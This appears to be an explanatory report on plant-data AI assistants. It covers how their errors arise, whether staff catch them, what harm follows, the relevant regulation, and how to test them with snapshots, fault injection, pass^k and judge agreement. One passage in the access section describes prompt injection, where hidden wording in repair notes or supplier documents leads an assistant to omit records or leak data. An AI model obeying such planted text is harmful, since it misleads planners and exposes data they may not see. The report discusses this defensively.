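In the SilentGuard experiment, by contrast, a reviewer model that checked each call before it ran left 73.8% of counts wrong, almost the same share as with no protection. The two results are compatible because a missing tool call leaves a gap in the log that a reviewer can find, but when a database ignores a filter, both the call and the reply can look normal.

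### Which check fits which error

Judging from their designs, the three approaches would catch quite different errors in the pump example.

| Error | Count check | Citation check | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintenance system ignores the filter for open orders | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| The assistant never queries the stock database | No | Only if it requires a stock record for each pump | Likely |
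| The answer gives a number that no tool returned | Only if it is a count | No, if the cited record exists | Likely |
| The assistant uses a valid code for the wrong pump | No | No | Only if the mismatch is apparent |
| Every query reads last night's copy | No | No, unless it checks the time | Unlikely |

No study seems to have tested the three together on plant data. They could complement each other, since a critic can review the whole process while exact checks test individual replies. But adding checks wouldn't catch an outdated copy of the data unless at least one compared it with the plant's current state.

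### Do sources help people find errors?

Showing sources makes people somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant. Some answers were wrong, and each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

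| What came with the answer | People who agreed when it was wrong | People who agreed when it was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| An explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to agree with either. Even when people got sources without an explanation, about two-thirds accepted the wrong answer. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, but people opened at least one in only 22–28% of cases. People who got sources with a wrong answer were more confident in their final answer than those who got the wrong answer alone (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale).

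The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong without help, so many participants may have agreed with the wrong answers because they matched their own guesses. A planner who knows the pumps might do better, but a planner with 20 questions to get through may open even fewer links than a paid participant with eight.

A larger and more recent study, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), found smaller effects. Its 5,151 participants saw answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various labels for sources or the assistant's confidence. The labels slightly changed how accurate the answers seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured people's impressions, not whether they could find errors.

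Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what a confidence label meant. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so users didn't need to check it. Staff at a plant that labels answers "high confidence" could therefore check them less. A safer label would state what the software did, for example "all three counts add up" or "stock data from 9:40".

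The source of a database answer is often the query itself. According to *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), users struggle to find and repair errors in system-written SQL, especially errors of meaning. Showing the query lets users who can read SQL check it, but it also gives them more work, which the paper calls the "verification burden".

Plain-language explanations of a query may help such users. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), participants found explanations and examples more useful for identifying errors in a query than for repairing them, and non-experts benefited most. These explanations describe what the system did, whereas those that increased agreement with wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues gave reasons why the answer was correct.

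None of these studies tested maintenance planners, but they suggest putting the evidence in the answer itself instead of behind a link. The assistant could state that fourteen pumps had an alarm, six of those have open repair orders, eight remain, and five of the eight have a bearing in stock. If it reported nine remaining pumps instead of eight, the planner could notice the error without opening anything.

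## What harm can a wrong answer do in a plant, and who is responsible for checking it?

A wrong answer causes physical harm through what people do, or fail to do, after reading it. False reassurance is often the most dangerous error, because a planner who believes a pump is healthy has no reason to inspect it. Interlocks and other protections can still work when the assistant is wrong, but some maintenance decisions depend only on its answer. Official guidance makes people responsible for safety, but experiments in other fields suggest that people will miss some of the assistant's errors.

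### From an answer to the plant floor

Suppose an incomplete alarm list leaves pump P-10 out of the planner's answer. The crew repairs other pumps while P-10's bearing keeps wearing. If P-10 carries cooling water, its failure may stop production. If it carries a flammable liquid, a damaged seal could start a fire.

In a food factory, a quality manager might ask whether a batch stayed hot enough for long enough. If the assistant reads the wrong cooker, it will report a real temperature from a different food. The manager may then release an undercooked batch to customers, who have no way to check it.

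Wrong answers about isolating equipment probably lead most directly to injury. Before technicians open a pump, they isolate it by cutting its power and closing the valves on either side. If a technician asks which valves isolate P-10 and gets those for P-101, P-10 could still be under pressure when the technician opens it.

Some assistants recommend actions as well as reporting data. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), researchers connected GPT-4o to live temperatures, pressures and flows on a test rig. The model gave operators control procedures that made changes in 5% steps, with 30-second holds between them. It also warned them about inconsistent readings, such as a negative flow.

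*AI-driven troubleshooting for TrueBeam systems* describes a GPT-4.1 chatbot that uses a hospital's own machine logs to help staff fix radiotherapy machines. The chatbot's faults included steps in the wrong order, missing safety information and outdated guidance. Someone who follows a procedure with a missing safety step could be hurt straight away, whereas a planner who gets a list of pumps still has to decide what to do with it.

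### False reassurance and false alarm

A mechanic who responds to a false alarm usually opens the pump, finds a good bearing and reports the mistake. False reassurance is harder to catch because nobody goes to check the pump, so the error can last until a routine inspection or a breakdown.

Unneeded inspections and missed failures also differ in cost. Suppose a bearing inspection costs $1,000 and would prevent a $50,000 breakdown if the bearing is failing. The inspection is worthwhile if the probability that the bearing is failing is above 2%, because 2% of $50,000 is $1,000.

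Now suppose that 10% of pumps like this one have a failing bearing, and that the assistant misses one in five of these but never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 pumps, it clears 90 healthy ones and two failing ones, so a pump it has cleared still has a 2.2% chance of having a failing bearing. That chance is small, but the planner should still inspect the pump.

False alarms can do serious damage when real faults are rare. Suppose ten out of 1,000 pumps have a failing bearing. An assistant that finds nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy pumps will produce about 59 warnings, of which 50 are false. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners advise plant owners to make this comparison between false and true positives. They warn that false alarms distract operators and can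 cause unnecessary shutdowns or even safety incidents.

Staff who see mostly false warnings may also ignore the next real one. Researchers call this disuse, as opposed to misuse, which is relying on a tool too much. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) proposes a way to study both in nuclear power. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from their general willingness to accept answers. For example, a planner who accepts every answer never rejects a correct one but also misses every error.

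### Which protections still work?

The protections that plants already have against human error and equipment failure also protect against the assistant's errors, as long as they don't rely on the assistant for information.

| Protection | Why it can still work | How a wrong answer can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm, which alerts operators to an abnormal reading | It reads the sensor directly | Staff dismiss it because the assistant wrongly reported that the sensor was faulty |
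| An interlock, which stops a machine or keeps it from starting in a dangerous condition | It has its own sensors and logic | Staff bypass it for maintenance after reading a wrong answer |
| A permit to work, which authorizes a dangerous job and lists the necessary isolations | Someone checks the isolations at the machine | Everyone copies the same wrong equipment code from the assistant |
| An independent inspection | The inspector takes new measurements | The inspector uses the assistant's list to decide what to inspect |

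A second signature on the permit adds little if both people read the same answer. The permit protects the technician at P-10 only if someone checks the valve labels against the plant's drawings and confirms that the pump has no pressure or power before work starts.

Interlocks also act late. One that stops a pump when its bearing overheats may prevent a fire, but it won't save the bearing or the day's production.

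Some decisions have no second check. A planner may postpone a repair because the assistant found no alarms, or decide not to order a spare because it found one in stock. An engineer may treat a fault as a one-off because the assistant found no earlier cases. The bonding station's supposedly excellent record could have led to such a decision.

### Do staff notice wrong answers?

There is little direct evidence about plant staff. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory in *Trustworthiness and Trust*. The laboratory is studying chat tools that let nuclear operators ask about a plant's current state. The researchers concluded that nobody had yet studied how the particular risks of nuclear plants affect trust in language models. In other settings, higher risk sometimes made people check more carefully and sometimes rely on automation more.

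AI decision support in power-grid control rooms was also still in its infancy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). GridOptions, one of the first such tools in a control room, suggests plans for relieving overloaded lines, and operators keep full control.

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. Twenty people, mostly computer science students, answered questions about a simulated factory with a GPT-4o chatbot and an ordinary dashboard. One task was to find the cutting machine that wasted the most money while idling. Participants were clearly faster with the chatbot on two of the four tasks and made clearly better decisions with it on one. The other comparisons showed no clear difference.

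Twelve participants rated the chatbot more useful than the dashboard, and two preferred the dashboard. But when Figliè and colleagues asked which they would use if they needed to be confident in the answer, 18 chose the dashboard and nobody chose the chatbot alone. Some had tested the chatbot by repeating a question. This can reveal inconsistent answers, but it can't reveal an error caused by an incomplete alarm list, because the chatbot will give the same wrong answer every time.

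People may also act differently under pressure than they planned to. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes pilots who said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, then did so in a simulator. Stein also reviews a study of clinicians in 13 US states who diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss.

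Members of the public also often follow bad advice. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment in which 359 people followed a chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

Another study, described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, asked people about visual details in films and used a model that usually got the answers wrong. Access to the model's advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%. In a plant, people often go and look at the machine because they don't know the answer.

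Plant staff may well do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, with four that didn't. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. Several of the nine paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake.

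According to the systematic reviews that Stein cites, experts are generally less likely than novices to follow wrong advice or miss problems that the automation didn't flag, but they still do both. In one study, trainee doctors' accuracy at reading heart tracings fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate.

### What makes people check

People's success in catching wrong answers depends on how much effort checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra work. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The answer to the pump question is hard to check, because a planner may have to repeat the whole search to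 find out whether a pump is missing.

Making people more suspicious of an assistant may not be enough to make them rely on it less. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an assistant that showed the evidence for each claim in its answers about research papers. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less.

The 192 users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often verified answers that mattered to their work or personal lives, but usually accepted answers about minor tasks. "Did unit 2 have any alarms last night?" sounds like a minor question, and it will still seem minor if the assistant wrongly answers no, so the user may not check the answer.

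Stein argues that a tool that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after users have learned that they usually don't need to check it. Adding people doesn't necessarily help, since teams in one experiment were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had missed. A sense of personal accountability reduced errors, but merely following procedure did not give the same protection.

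This supports naming one person who must check the facts behind each important decision. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking that person to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation can also reduce overreliance. For example, a planner could write down which pumps they expect to need work before opening the assistant's list. This takes time, so it makes most sense when a mistake would have serious consequences.

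### The record of accidents

A plant-data assistant could contribute to an accident without appearing in any public record of it. If a planner postpones a repair because of a wrong answer and an accident follows, investigators may identify a worn bearing as the cause and look no further. They would need the question, the answer and the data behind it to find the assistant's part. A lack of reported accidents would therefore be weak evidence that these assistants are safe.

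*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three language models to look for overreliance in 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. An entry counted if all three models agreed that people had relied on an AI system without adequate checks. The count covers every kind of AI, so it can't show how often plant assistants cause harm.

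The danger of trusting a system's answer without checking it is clearer in older automation. In 2003, during the Iraq war, crews of the US Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. Stein cites an analysis that attributed this to unwarranted trust in the system's classification and to training that put too little emphasis on checking it independently. The crews had to decide far faster than maintenance planners do, but they too were supposed to provide the final check.

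### What the assistant can read and change

An assistant with only read access can mislead someone, but it can't close a repair order or start a pump. With write access to the maintenance system, it could close the wrong order, and with write access to the control system, it could operate equipment before anyone had read its answer. *NuHF Claw* (2026) warns that giving an AI agent unrestricted authority in a nuclear control room would violate defense in depth, the principle that several independent protections should stand between a fault and an accident.

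Read access carries risks too. A large query can overload a network, and a permanent connection from the office into the control network gives attackers another way in. CISA and its partners therefore prefer systems that send data out of the control network without letting the assistant connect back into it. The assistant then reads a copy of the data, which may be out of date. For most maintenance questions, the added safety is worth the delay if the answer shows how old the copy is.

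An assistant can also reveal data that the user isn't allowed to see if it searches every source for every user through one account with broad access. A contractor who has access only to repair orders might then learn about production volumes or the plant's layout. Telling the model to withhold such data is a weak protection. It is safer for the harness to run each query under the user's own access rights, so that forbidden data never reach the model.

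Readings that look harmless on their own may be sensitive when combined. CISA and its partners note that temperatures, pressures and flows can reveal how a plant operates, and that network diagrams and equipment lists remain useful to attackers for years. They advise owners not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by outside companies. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish them from those of staff.

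A language model reads everything as text, so it could mistake wording hidden in a repair note or supplier document for an instruction. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and the agencies list it among the risks of AI in plants. It could make an assistant omit a record or reveal information it shouldn't.

No instruction to the model can reliably prevent this, so the surrounding software has to enforce the limits. If an assistant has only read access and the user's own rights, a hidden instruction can still distort its answer, but it can't change a record or retrieve data that the user couldn't already see. If an assistant can edit records, a person should approve each change after seeing exactly what it will do.

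### What official guidance expects

Nine agencies from seven countries published the voluntary CISA guidance on December 3, 2025. They include Australia's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies' clearest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in systems that control physical equipment. One reason they give is that the models may fabricate answers. They say language models typically belong in a company's business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the plant.

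Asking for a list of open repair orders isn't a safety decision, but the list may be the main evidence for one, such as whether a pump with a leaking seal can keep running. A plant can therefore formally follow the advice while the assistant in effect makes the choice. To avoid this, someone should confirm the safety-critical facts from the equipment itself or from the original records.

"Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," the agencies write. They let each organization divide up the work, but expect it to set out who is responsible for what before an incident. The person who signs the permit, releases the batch or postpones the repair seems the right one to check the facts behind that decision. The site's management has to give them the time and access to do so.

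The guidance also covers suppliers, who should tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice. Plants should keep staff able to work without the assistant, train them to check its output against other sensors, and plan for its failure.

Nuclear regulators have been more tentative. In 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators published a paper on developing AI for nuclear applications. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it covers how to manage AI systems based on the consequences of failure and how independently the AI acts. But the regulators state that the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024).

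The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it began a broader review in June 2023 of whether its existing rules suit AI. It was still discussing regulatory questions about AI at a workshop on September 15, 2026. The agency has started to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which matters when searching for its current position. The change follows an executive order described on the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

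The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that participants in an international project run by the OECD's nuclear agency considered explainability insufficient for AI systems in uses with higher safety consequences. For example, even if an assistant clearly explains why a pump is safe to open, workers still need a pressure test.

### Does the EU AI Act cover an assistant that only informs?

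The EU's AI Act can apply to maintenance assistants, but it probably doesn't put most of them in its high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties. Critical infrastructure is one of the high-risk areas the Act lists. As AI Tech Connect (2026) summarizes it, that entry covers "safety components" for water, gas, electricity and road traffic. A food factory's stock assistant would fall outside that entry, whatever its error rate.

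An assistant at a power station may count as a safety component under the Act. The 2024 text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. An assistant that lists open repair orders probably isn't a safety component, but one that staff use to confirm that a protective system is working is much more likely to be, even if it never controls anything.

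The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas from the high-risk category. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* mentions narrow procedural tasks and certain activities that people review. These exemptions may help the supplier of a simple search tool, but an assistant isn't automatically exempt because a person reads its answers. The Act has a separate route to high-risk classification for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, including machinery.

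The high-risk duties for critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2, 2027. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, confirms that the amendments were in force by July 29, 2026, and Cooley, another law firm, includes critical infrastructure among the delayed uses. For AI built into regulated products, the new deadline is in 2028.

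## How should such an assistant be tested before and during use?

A plant should test an assistant on questions its own staff ask, using a frozen copy of its data, and score the sources, the queries and the answer separately. It should ask each question several times and include some that can't be answered from the data. An assistant that answers 300 out of 300 questions correctly could still have an error rate of almost 1%, so experts should keep checking a sample of answers after staff start using the assistant.

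### What to measure

A single accuracy score doesn't show an engineer what to fix. On the pump question, whose correct answer is five pumps, a tester can check six things.

| What to measure | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|
| Right sources | The assistant queries the historian, the maintenance system, the bill of materials and the stock database |
| Right queries | The alarm query covers unit 2 and the last 30 days |
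| Correct values | Every pump on the list has an alarm, no open repair order and a bearing in stock |
| Complete list | All five pumps are on it |
| Correct abstention | If the stock database is offline, the assistant reports that it can't tell which pumps have a spare |
| Same answer on repetition | Five runs on the same data give the same five pumps |

To check the sources and queries, the tester needs the log of tool calls as well as the answer. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) turns archived sensor readings from buildings into test conversations, in which a simulated user asks a question, supplies missing details, changes the request and asks for evidence. Checking only the final answer would have missed 123 of 216 failed runs. In one kind of task, the assistant had to find the top-ranked sensor for a month and then inspect the quality of that sensor's data. In 28 of 40 failed runs,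 it inspected a different sensor.

Missing any required step counted as a failure, so some of the 123 runs might have done no harm. But an assistant that gets the right number from the wrong sensor does so by luck, and the two sensors may give different readings another day.

### Precision and recall

The correctness of a list depends on both its precision, the share of listed items that belong there, and its recall, the share of all correct items that it includes.

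Suppose the assistant lists six pumps, including four of the five correct ones and two that are already under repair. Its precision is 4/6, or 67%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Other faulty answers to the same question have very different scores.

| Answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five correct pumps | 100% | 80% |
| Four correct pumps and two under repair | 67% | 80% |
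| All eight pumps with an alarm and no open order | 63% | 100% |
| All fourteen pumps with an alarm | 36% | 100% |

The Data Agent Benchmark's scripts ignore extra false statements, so they would pass both answers with 100% recall. Ma and colleagues explain that detecting such statements would require a person or an LLM judge. A plant can often avoid this problem by having the assistant return pump identifiers in a fixed format, which ordinary code can compare with the correct list.

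Prose answers are harder to score. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model splits both the response and the reference answer into single claims and matches them. In an example from Adobe, where they work, the response made about 14 claims and the reference answer about 12. Five matched, so precision was 36% and recall 42%. The response had used the wrong datasets, yet it scored 8.5 out of 9 for tone and 8.0 for clarity, and its overall score was 5.1. If a plant averages style and accuracy scores, good style could lead it to approve an inaccurate assistant.

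### Right once or right every time

A planner usually asks a question once, so an assistant that is right on some attempts and wrong on others is a problem. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service assistants, introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds.

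If an assistant answers a question correctly 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance of at least one correct answer in five attempts is 99.999%, and a vendor could quote either figure for the same assistant.

To estimate Pass^k, a tester runs each question n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that question is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded:

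Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so Pass^2 is 54%.

Average accuracy can't replace Pass^5, the share of questions an assistant answers correctly on all five attempts. Suppose one assistant has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, while another always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails the rest. Both average 90%, but Pass^5 is 59% for the first and 90% for the second. The second is easier to manage because its failures are predictable, so engineers can find the questions it fails and block them or write functions for them.

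Which model looks best can depend on whether a test counts the runs passed or the questions passed on every attempt. In Kim and Lee's test on building data, Anthropic's Opus passed 238 of 267 runs and OpenAI's GPT passed 229. But GPT passed all three attempts on 76 of the 89 questions, and Opus on only 67. Some runs had no clear result, but too few to reverse the order.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds. They reset the databases after every attempt so that one run couldn't affect the next. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would have completed almost none of them all 20 times, so it must have been highly dependable on nearly half the tasks and much less so on the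 rest. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. These tasks require changes to records, so the figures don't predict how consistently an assistant would read plant data.

Published scores often don't show how consistently an assistant succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting only the success rate for one attempt, often from a single run. Patel and colleagues adopted Pass^k for AssetOpsBench because repeated tries are impractical in industry, but by default they report scores for k = 1, a single attempt. GPT-4.1's score of 65% therefore doesn't show how many tasks it would complete every time.

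Repeating a test can't expose errors that recur in every run, such as those from an incomplete alarm list. *Bank-World* (2026) notes, in a test of banking tasks, that Pass^k predicts future runs only if the attempts are independent and made under the same conditions. If a storekeeper takes a bearing from stock between two runs, the assistant can correctly give two different answers.

Staff will also word the same question in different ways. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how well a model copes with this by dividing its accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. A drop from 90% to 72%, for example, gives a score of 0.8. Using this and other measures, they tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

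### What a clean test proves

Suppose an assistant makes no errors on 300 independent questions. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%.

A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of questions, which works well except for very small tests.

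| Questions answered without an error | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an assistant answers 300 test questions without error, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is 1.0%. A single error raises that limit to about 1.6%. At a site where staff ask 200 questions a week, a 1% error rate means two wrong answers a week on average.

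The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. Thirty questions asked in ten wordings each provide much less evidence than 300 separate questions, because one wrong link between two tables could make the answers to all ten versions of a question wrong. Running 30 questions ten times each has the same weakness.

The result also applies only to questions like those in the test. If 270 of the 300 questions need one source and 30 need several, a test with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5% on the multi-source questions. It's best to draw the questions at random from those that staff have actually asked, then add more of the rare but dangerous kinds and report the results for those separately. After a change of model, the plant needs to run the test again.

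### Can a language model grade the answers?

Ordinary code can grade answers that are numbers or lists. For explanations, developers often use an LLM judge, but they should first compare its verdicts with those of experts. The agreement rate can be misleading, because a judge that approves every answer will agree with the experts on all the good ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

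A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance. Suppose an expert and a judge each approve 80% of answers. By chance, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

Kim and Lee's own review is an extreme case. Two people checked 87 runs and agreed on 86, but kappa was 0 because one of them had approved every run. That reviewer's approvals therefore couldn't help identify which runs were good.

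Four experts graded a sample of 40 AssetOpsBench tasks. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 69% of cases (kappa 0.44), so Patel and colleagues chose Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed with the experts much better. GPT-4.1 had completed the most tasks as an assistant, so the best assistant isn't necessarily the best judge. Even among the experts, agreement on task completion, the measure behind the benchmark's headline scores, had a kappa of only 0.62, compared with 0.79 for data retrieval.

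A judge's task can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Carnegie Mellon study of broken tools, Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs by type of behavior, such as drifting from the goal or retrying in a loop. The models agreed on 67% of runs, with a kappa of 0.58. When they instead compared each final answer with the known correct one, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. The second task also had fewer categories, so having the correct answer may not explain the whole improvement. Both judges were Anthropic models and could share the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues' two judges, both from OpenAI, also often disagreed about types of failure, with kappas of 0.42 to 0.46 for the main ones.

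A judge can be misleading without a reference answer. Tamhane and colleagues compared three versions of a judge with human experts on 53 cases, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The judge with no reference answer scored −0.38, so it tended to approve what the experts rejected. It had applied the assistant's own criteria for success without checking the data. A reference answer described in prose raised the score to 0.33, and one produced by code raised it to 0.43, which is only moderate agreement.

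Some factory studies nevertheless test assistants without reference answers. *FactoryLLM* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 30 questions about a mobile robot and its control software. Every model scored above 0.88 for groundedness, which measures whether an answer follows from the retrieved passages. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the software retrieved the wrong passage. At Ontario Power Generation, scores of this kind did not show the difference that plant experts saw.

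### Errors in the answer key

The reference answers can be wrong too. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report errors in 52.8% of the entries in BIRD Mini-Dev, a widely used set of database questions, and in 62.8% of the 121 entries with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer and harder test. An AI reviewer ran its own queries to flag suspicious entries, and SQL experts then decided which ones contained errors.

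Some reference queries didn't match the question, and others were based on a misreading of the data. In one query, the writer had swapped longitude and latitude. Another used an enrollment column that included kindergarten, although the question asked about grades 1 through 12. Some questions were ambiguous.

These errors affected the rankings. When the team corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, some moved by up to nine places. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh to first, because many of its correct answers had been marked wrong against the faulty answer key.

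A plant could easily make the same kind of mistake, for example by counting postponed repair orders as closed. Ma and colleagues' procedure is a good example to follow. Two people solved every question independently, then compared their answers. Most disagreements about the questions came from unclear wording, so the team rewrote those questions until another person reached the intended answer.

Another approach is to calculate the expected answers from simulated data. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) generates records for a fictional company and derives the answers from those records. Calculating the answers instead of writing them by hand prevents copying errors and outdated answers, but an answer can still be wrong if whoever wrote the code misread the question.

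### Freezing the plant

Live data make it hard to know what the right answer was. Ma and colleagues excluded questions that depend on live external APIs from the Data Agent Benchmark because those questions have no single stable answer. They also couldn't keep finding and correcting errors in constantly changing data.

A plant can test the assistant on a snapshot, a copy of every source as it stood at one moment, so that the correct answers stay the same. The assistant's clock has to match the snapshot. If the snapshot ends on November 5 and the clock is set to December 5, a search for alarms in the last 30 days will find almost nothing. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) gives a good example from an experiment with simulated factory data. The scenario took place at 11:00 on November 5, 2025, and no participant could see later data, so the researchers could score everyone against the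 same correct answers.

The tester should also check which dates the assistant puts in its queries. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, found that models answering questions from the web sometimes retrieved a date from 2024 and treated it as the current date, although the year was 2026.

The assistant should query the snapshot with the same tools, limits and access rights it would have on the live systems. If a tester loads the alarm log from a complete file, they won't discover that the real historian returns only the first 1,000 alarms.

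A simulated plant is easier to reset than a real one. Chethan's factory simulator produces identical data whenever it starts from the same settings, and generates 30 days of records in under ten seconds. Engineers can therefore change the assistant, rerun the same questions and attribute any difference in the answers to the change or to the model's randomness. But simulated data tend to vary less than real data. *Semantic Graph Unification for Industrial Digital Threads* (2026) reports that its data, from 11 simulated manufacturing systems, lack the seasonal patterns and sudden changes of operating mode found in real plants.

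### Faults and questions with no answer

Testing on a clean snapshot of the database shows how the assistant performs when everything works. Testers can then introduce one fault at a time, such as cutting the alarm list in half or freezing a sensor reading at its last value, to see how the assistant responds.

Kaynar and colleagues' method is easy to copy. For each task, they chose one tool call to break. They ran the task without a fault and then with each suitable type of fault, three times per condition and in a fresh environment each time. The run without a fault matters because testers can't learn how an assistant handles a fault in a task it already fails. Testers also have to confirm that the fault took effect, because the assistant may never make the call they planned to break, as happened in 118 of the 2,100 runs.

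Introducing faults can test the warning system as well as the assistant. In the simulation with 11 manufacturing systems, the researchers deliberately set one simulator's clock wrong. Two of the software's 20 data-quality checks, both on whether the data were current, then passed only partially.

Some questions should go unanswered even when nothing is broken, such as the AssetOpsBench request for a forecast from a chiller that was switched off. Kim and Lee create such cases automatically. Their software measures how much of a sensor's weekly record is missing, and fixed rules determine whether the assistant should report a value or abstain.

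A test needs to count both answers to unanswerable questions and abstentions on answerable ones, since an assistant that always abstains would get every unanswerable question right. It should also include questions whose true answer is "none". If no pump in unit 3 had an alarm, the assistant should say so, but if the unit's alarm log is offline, it should say that it can't tell. A tester can ask the same question in both situations and see whether the answer changes.

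### Checking answers on live data

To detect whether a recent software update broke a connection, the plant needs tests that run on live data rather than a snapshot. The correct answers change with the data, so Tamhane and colleagues propose storing each reference answer as a program instead of a fixed value. When the test runs, the program and the assistant query the same data at about the same time, and the judge compares the results.

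Zhou and colleagues use this method for 320 questions about subjects such as weather and share prices, on which the best models scored about 46%. *LiveSearch* (2026) applies it to financial questions, keeping the wording fixed while a program updates the answer. There is less evidence that the method works on company databases. Tamhane and colleagues used simulated customer data, and in their detailed example, the program retrieved a stored answer instead of calculating one from live data.

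A plant engineer could write a reference query for the pump question, have it reviewed, and set the harness to compare its result with the assistant's every night. If the data might change between the two runs, the harness can run the reference query both before and after the assistant, and discard the test if the two reference results differ. This method can't detect errors in the database that both rely on. If the stock database still lists a bearing that someone took yesterday, the assistant and the reference query will both count it, and someone will have to check the shelf to find the mistake.

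Staff will also ask questions that no reference query covers, so experts should regularly review a random sample of logged answers. Complaints reveal only the errors that users noticed, and a planner rarely notices that a pump is missing from an answer. Reviewing 25 answers a week would cover 300 in 12 weeks. If all were correct, the plant could again put the error rate below about 1%, as long as neither the model nor the tools had changed in the meantime.

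Ideally, the reviewer should work out the answer before looking at the assistant's. To make this possible, the log must contain the question, the time, every query and every result, because a stock table that holds only current quantities can't show what was on the shelf last Tuesday. Answers such as "no alarms" or "no open orders" deserve extra checks, because nobody is likely to follow them up.
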